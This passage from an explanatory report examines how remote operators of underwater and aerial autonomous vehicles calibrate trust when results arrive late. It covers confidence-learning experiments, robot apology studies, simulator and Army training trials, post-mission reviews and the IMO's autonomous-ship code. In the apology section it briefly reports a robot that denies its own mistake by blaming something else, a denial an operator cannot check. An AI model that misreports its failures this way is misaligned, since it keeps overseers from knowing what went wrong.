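| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People learned within a few minutes to correct for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. Among people who saw it, 44% still got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

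Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

log-odds of belief = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI system and *w* is how strongly their belief follows its stated confidence. Each result changes both numbers in proportion to the prediction error. In the group with inflated confidence, the fitted values imply that people who saw a stated confidence of 60% at first believed the answer had about a 70% chance of being right, and by the end about a 32% chance. The true figure was about 1%, so they had learned that the stated confidence was too high but still underestimated by how much.

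The change in *w* also depends on the stated confidence in that trial, so people need to know which confidence report goes with which result, and a summary removes this information. In the first and last groups in the table, the AI system's average confidence was about 50% and it was right half the time. Its high-confidence answers were nearly always right in one group and nearly always wrong in the other, but a summary of either group would make it look perfectly calibrated. A remote operator who receives only the average confidence and the number of successes could not detect the reversal.

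Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the right answers are late or missing, but did not test this. Their participants saw 50 results in about nine minutes. A survey team that makes ten dives a season would need five seasons to see that many, and engineers would probably change the vehicle's software in the meantime.

### Apologies and explanations for failures found late

After a failure is discovered, the vehicle can also send a message intended to restore trust. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which a robot picked up wrong boxes and could then apologise, promise to do better, explain that it had seen the wrong serial number, or deny the mistake by claiming that "something else must have gone wrong". An operator who discovers a bad survey three days later may have no way to check an explanation or a denial, unlike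 someone standing beside the robot, who can look at the box.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a simulated office evacuation to study when a robot's apology or promise best restores trust. The robot made a mistake, and later offered to lead the participant to an exit in an emergency. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that 40% of people followed the robot if it had apologised or made a promise right after the mistake, compared with 79% if it did so during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow it. Greetings and other neutral remarks did not restore trust. In a follow-up experiment, Nayyar and Wagner again found the later message more effective, and people's decisions depended strongly on whether they had paid attention to it.

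The delay in these experiments was between the mistake and the apology. For a remote operator, the longer delay is often between the mistake and its discovery, and no one appears to have tested how apologies work when a mistake is discovered late. The results suggest that a message can lose much of its effect if the next decision comes long after it.

More people following the robot is also a questionable measure of success. An apology doesn't make the robot more reliable, so the 79% may have included people who should have found their own way out. The useful part of the message for an operator is what failed and whether it has been fixed. Operators need to hear about the failure as soon as it is known, because other plans may depend on the bad data. They need the cause and the repair again when deciding whether to send the vehicle back out.

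## Training, trials and review after the mission

An operator can also learn about a vehicle before or after missions. A survey team that makes ten dives a season needs to do this, because dive results come too slowly to show how reliable the vehicle is, even when the team sees every one. If the vehicle succeeds on 95% of dives, the team has a 60% chance of a season without a failure. If it succeeds on only 85%, the chance is still 20%.

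### What a simulator can teach

A simulator can show trainees each result immediately and run more missions in a week than a survey team runs in years. Instructors can also make failures frequent, so trainees see how a failing vehicle appears to an operator who has only a few status messages.

A simulated vehicle fails as often as its programmers decide, so trainees can't learn the real vehicle's success rate from it unless someone already knows that rate. They can still learn which conditions cause trouble, what the early signs look like and how to read a log.

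Instructors can then add the delays back one at a time. Suppose trainees estimate the chance of success before every simulated dive. In the first stage, they see each result immediately. In the second, they get all the results at the end of the session, in the third they get them the following day, and in the fourth they never learn some of them. If a trainee's estimates are good in the first stage and poor in the second, batching is the problem, and the instructor can explain that a summary of 20 results should affect an estimate as much as 20 results seen one at a time.

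Instructors should also say how long each delay is, since the simulated learners described earlier did badly mainly when they misjudged the delay. Practice alone may not be enough, because people in the experiment by Cotet and colleagues neglected delayed information more as they practiced. This staged course is a proposal based on research about learning, and none of the training studies below used it.

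### What may not carry over to real missions

Frequent failures can teach trainees to overreact to warning signs. Suppose the vehicle's status messages stop for a while in 80% of failed missions and 10% of successful ones. The meaning of such a gap depends on how common failures are:

odds of failure after a gap = odds of failure before it × (80% / 10%)

Suppose a gap occurs in 80% of missions that fail and 10% of missions that succeed. If 30% of simulated missions fail, a simulated mission with a gap has a 77% chance of failing. If only 5% of real missions fail, a real mission with a gap has a 30% chance. An operator who still expects 77% will abort many missions that would have gone well. The 80-to-10 ratio carries over to real work if the simulator is realistic, but the failure rate doesn't, so instructors need to teach the real failure rate separately.

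Training may also lead an operator to underestimate the vehicle. Suppose a trainee sees 40 simulated missions with a 70% success rate and gives them the same weight as real ones, but the real vehicle succeeds 95% of the time and the alternative 80%. Under Beta–Bernoulli updating, the operator would need 27 real results before their estimate rose above 80%. But an operator who follows the reliance rule would choose the alternative and never collect those results.

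Operators who get plenty of feedback in training may get none at work. All the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment were given the correct answers during training, but those with the better alarm used it more effectively if feedback continued after training.

### Training people to expect a fallible pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short course could prepare people for automation that fails. Thirty teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed ground targets. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a person working for the researchers, who followed a script in another room.

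Every team had a 30-minute slide course and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions:

| Training | What set it apart |
|---|---|
| Control | Only the basic tasks and controls |
| Coordination | In practice, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or requesting key information, to get the team used to sharing it early |
| Trust calibration | Slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes; in practice it responded late, and a researcher told the team to resend the message |

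Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no planned failures, and each of the others had two. Three of these eight were failures of the pilot, such as repeatedly misunderstanding a message or, in a simulated cyberattack, flying towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Four were equipment failures, such as screens going blank. The remaining failure combined both kinds, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

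The trust calibration course did not make teams better at overcoming pilot or equipment failures. Teams that took the coordination course overcame more pilot failures than the control group (p = 0.024), but the course made no clear difference with equipment failures, where the researchers had expected it to help. Each group faced only 30 pilot failures in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Teams that took the coordination course also photographed targets more efficiently than the control group, but that test appears to treat hundreds of targets as independent observations when there were only 30 teams.

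The calibration course did affect one measure of trust. After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with "I trusted the pilot" on a 5-point scale. Agreement stayed about the same in the calibration group, which ended with higher trust than the coordination group (p = 0.049) or the control group (p = 0.002). A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no reliable difference.

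Trust that stays steady may still be poorly calibrated. The pilot worked properly in the first mission and then failed repeatedly, so participants who judged it by its recent record should have trusted it less, though any who had expected the failures all along could reasonably have kept the same opinion. Asking participants how likely the pilot was to handle the next target correctly would have helped to distinguish these cases. The researchers report a difference between the groups only after the last mission, so there is no clear sign that the warnings lowered initial expectations as intended.

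The participants also had no alternative to the pilot, because nobody else could fly the aircraft. Johnson and colleagues point out that calibrated trust could matter more where people can choose another way to do the task. The photographer could evaluate each photo as soon as it was taken, so the experiment can't show how the training would work when results arrive late.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) also reports a gap between trust and performance, in what seems to be the same four-drone experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe. Informing participants about the drones helped them tell the faulty drone from the others but improved their performance only slightly. These participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and also got feedback after every response, so the experiment can't show whether a briefing on accuracy alone would have been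 enough.

### The first advice people see

The order of events in training may matter too. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Five had worked as pilots or sensor operators for uncrewed aircraft. Software recommended routes, and its advice switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Participants could update a trust rating from 1 to 5 at any time.

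The quality of the advice in the first three minutes seemed to affect how participants responded during the rest of a 12-minute mission. They rejected an average of 2.7 good recommendations per mission when the early advice was poor, compared with 2.1 when it was good. Good advice also came at different times in the two kinds of mission, which could explain part of the difference. Still, an instructor who always begins with a flawless demonstration may create a first impression that trainees are slow to revise, and varying the order would take almost no extra effort.

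Participants read 81% of the sets of recommendations before responding, and they accepted nearly three times as many good recommendations as poor ones. Thirteen of the 28 did not report noticing that the quality varied, but they also accepted more of the good advice. An operator can therefore respond sensibly to differences in quality without being able to describe them, and a debriefing limited to operators' impressions would miss this.

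The software planned each route from the drone's position at that moment, but the drone kept flying while the participant checked the advice. If the participant then accepted the route, the drone first had to fly back, so a good route got worse the longer the participant took to check it. A trainee who didn't know this might blame the software for bad planning.

Hartzler and colleagues tested the live trust rating, not a training method. The ratings were related to how participants responded to advice, but not to how well they did in the mission. Participants often ignored the on-screen request for a rating until a researcher reminded them, which would be a nuisance on a real shift.

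### Live trials with soldiers

Working operators don't necessarily come to trust a vehicle after training on it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a US Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight of the twelve soldiers who took part formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner who controlled an armed uncrewed vehicle from inside a crewed one. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before a live-fire exercise.

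The crews reached the qualifying score in 23 of 28 engagements. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures. But the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the new technology. On a 7-point scale, operators rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.5.

These low ratings may have been accurate. The vehicle was at an early stage of development, had technical faults and could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues give no separate success rate for its autonomous functions, so the trial doesn't show whether the soldiers trusted them too little. The good gunnery scores don't show this either, because the crews did so much of the work themselves. The crews also missed chances to learn when the automation worked, because they avoided using it.

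The gunners had a low opinion of the vehicle's autonomous driving, although they had not used it. The researchers suggest that the operators may have influenced their opinion. If so, training one crew member could also change another's trust. However, the trial had only twelve soldiers and no group trained differently, so it can't show what effect the training had.

Few researchers have followed teams through real missions. *Dynamics of Trust Evolution and Calibration*, a project description from California State University, Northridge, notes that most studies of trust in human-machine teams involve one operator in a laboratory or simulator. The researchers planned to follow 30 to 40 people in three teams, including the one behind NASA's Mars Helicopter. In *Performance Trust in High-Stakes Heterogeneous Human-Machine Teams*, Kim, Jannone and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with members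 of the Mars 2020 mission and Team CoSTAR.

### What operators want before the first mission

Before a new vehicle's first mission, operators have no results of their own by which to judge it. Schmitz and Braun asked 21 interviewees about this between November 2022 and March 2023, when the underwater vehicle MUM was not yet in use. The sample was small and unrepresentative.

Some people wanted live demonstrations that the vehicle worked, and others wanted documented tests, including randomly chosen scenarios and long-term studies. Several preferred parts that had already worked for years in other vehicles, and one would have taken adoption by competitors as a good sign. One wanted a manufacturer with a good reputation, and another wanted a design team that customers could call at any hour.

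Successful trials can justify less confidence than operators might think. A vehicle would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested. A reputable supplier may be quicker to fix a fault, but its reputation is weak evidence of how the vehicle will perform under ice.

The unit of measurement also matters. One interviewee said that one mistake a week would shatter their trust, but that could mean one failed mission in five or one bad decision among thousands.

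Another interviewee described sending a vehicle out of communication range and still feeling in control, because they had chosen to send it there. On such a mission, the launch is almost the only decision the operator makes, so they can't correct for a wrong estimate of the vehicle's reliability later.

People may not use the evidence they ask for. *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* (de Rosa and Strode, 2022) describes a NATO wargame in which military and civilian players ranked reliability and failure rates as the most important factors in trusting uncrewed maritime systems. But when they explained their decisions during play, they seldom mentioned failure rates and brought up endurance and situational awareness much more often. This is only weak evidence that they neglected failure rates, because players who assumed the same rate throughout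 would have had little reason to mention it.

### Reviewing the mission once the result is in

A review can correct an operator's estimate only if that estimate is known. Before launch, the operator should therefore write down a probability for each result that will arrive separately, such as a 95% chance that the vehicle returns and an 80% chance that the sonar data cover the whole area. The operator should also write down the alternative to using the vehicle and the reason for choosing the vehicle. A written prediction guards against *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to remember having expected an outcome once they know it.

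When a result arrives, perhaps weeks later, the team matches it to the prediction using the mission number and software version. Even a run of results can be hard to interpret. If an operator predicts a 90% chance of success for each of ten missions and seven succeed, the operator may be overconfident, but someone whose estimates were exactly right would see seven or fewer successes about 7% of the time.

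The team then replays the decision using only what the operator knew at the time. Ideally, a colleague who hasn't heard the outcome does the same. If the colleague would also have let the mission continue, the operator may have lacked information rather than judgement, and improving the status message would help more than criticising the operator.

The team also needs to check some cases that the vehicle did not flag. In the earlier example, with 20 errors hidden among 940 unflagged tasks, a random sample of 130 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample also gives an estimate for the whole set:

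total errors ≈ errors among flagged tasks + unflagged tasks × error rate in the sample

If the sample contains 3 errors, the estimate is 30 + 940 × 3/130, or about 52 errors in 1,000 tasks, with a wide 95% range of roughly 35 to 92. The checkers also need independent evidence, such as a site visit, because they may repeat the original mistake if they only look at the same blurred photograph again.

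Finally, the results have to reach the person who made the decision. At Fort Carson, evaluators recorded video and audio of each run. A review afterwards showed the novice crew problems in its own performance, such as slowness in finding targets. Brewer and colleagues argue that future reviews should also cover the robotic vehicles, which would let soldiers compare what they expected of the automation with what it did.

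The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Closest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Record a prediction | Laboratory studies that asked for a probability on every trial | They used predictions to measure beliefs, not to improve them |
| Match it with the outcome | Laboratory tests of immediate feedback, which improved use of a good alarm | Whether the benefit survives a long delay |
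| Replay the decision | Rover planners' replays and the Army's reviews | Neither account measures the effect on calibration |
| Audit unflagged cases | Sampling statistics; robotaxi companies also review some sessions | Whether operators change their estimates afterwards |
| Return results to the decision-maker | Experiments in which the same person decided and got feedback | How much is lost when results go to someone else |

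None of these studies tested the whole sequence on remote operators.

### What the rules require

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) meeting that produced its code for autonomous ships ended on 22 May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the code as non-mandatory, in force since 1 July 2026, and applicable to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

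IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) includes provisions on human oversight. Remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate and override it if necessary, and they should always be prepared to take over. To do this well, an operator needs some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong, but the provisions set no standard for that.

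The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* reports that, for now, the STCW convention's training and watchkeeping standards for seafarers "may be considered" for roles in remote operations centres. The convention was written for people who work on board.

Remote operators should also help validate a system in real-case scenarios before it is certified. This would give them first-hand experience of how it performs, which operators hired later would not get.

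The code's record-keeping provisions could support the review described above. Ships should log enough to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days. Authorities and accident investigators can request the logs, but the provisions don't mention giving results to operators. Thirty days may also be too short, because if an outcome takes six weeks to arrive, a company that keeps only the minimum may already have deleted the record of the decision.

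These rules may change. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expected to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan a phase of gathering experience with the code. Work on a mandatory version is due to continue in 2028.

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations, as amended in 2021, offers a comparison, though it mostly covers drones that stay within the pilot's sight. It requires people who fly small drones commercially to pass a knowledge test and then take refresher training every 24 months, but it doesn't require a flight test. The required subjects include weather, emergency procedures and decision-making, but none deals specifically with judging how reliable the drone's automation is.
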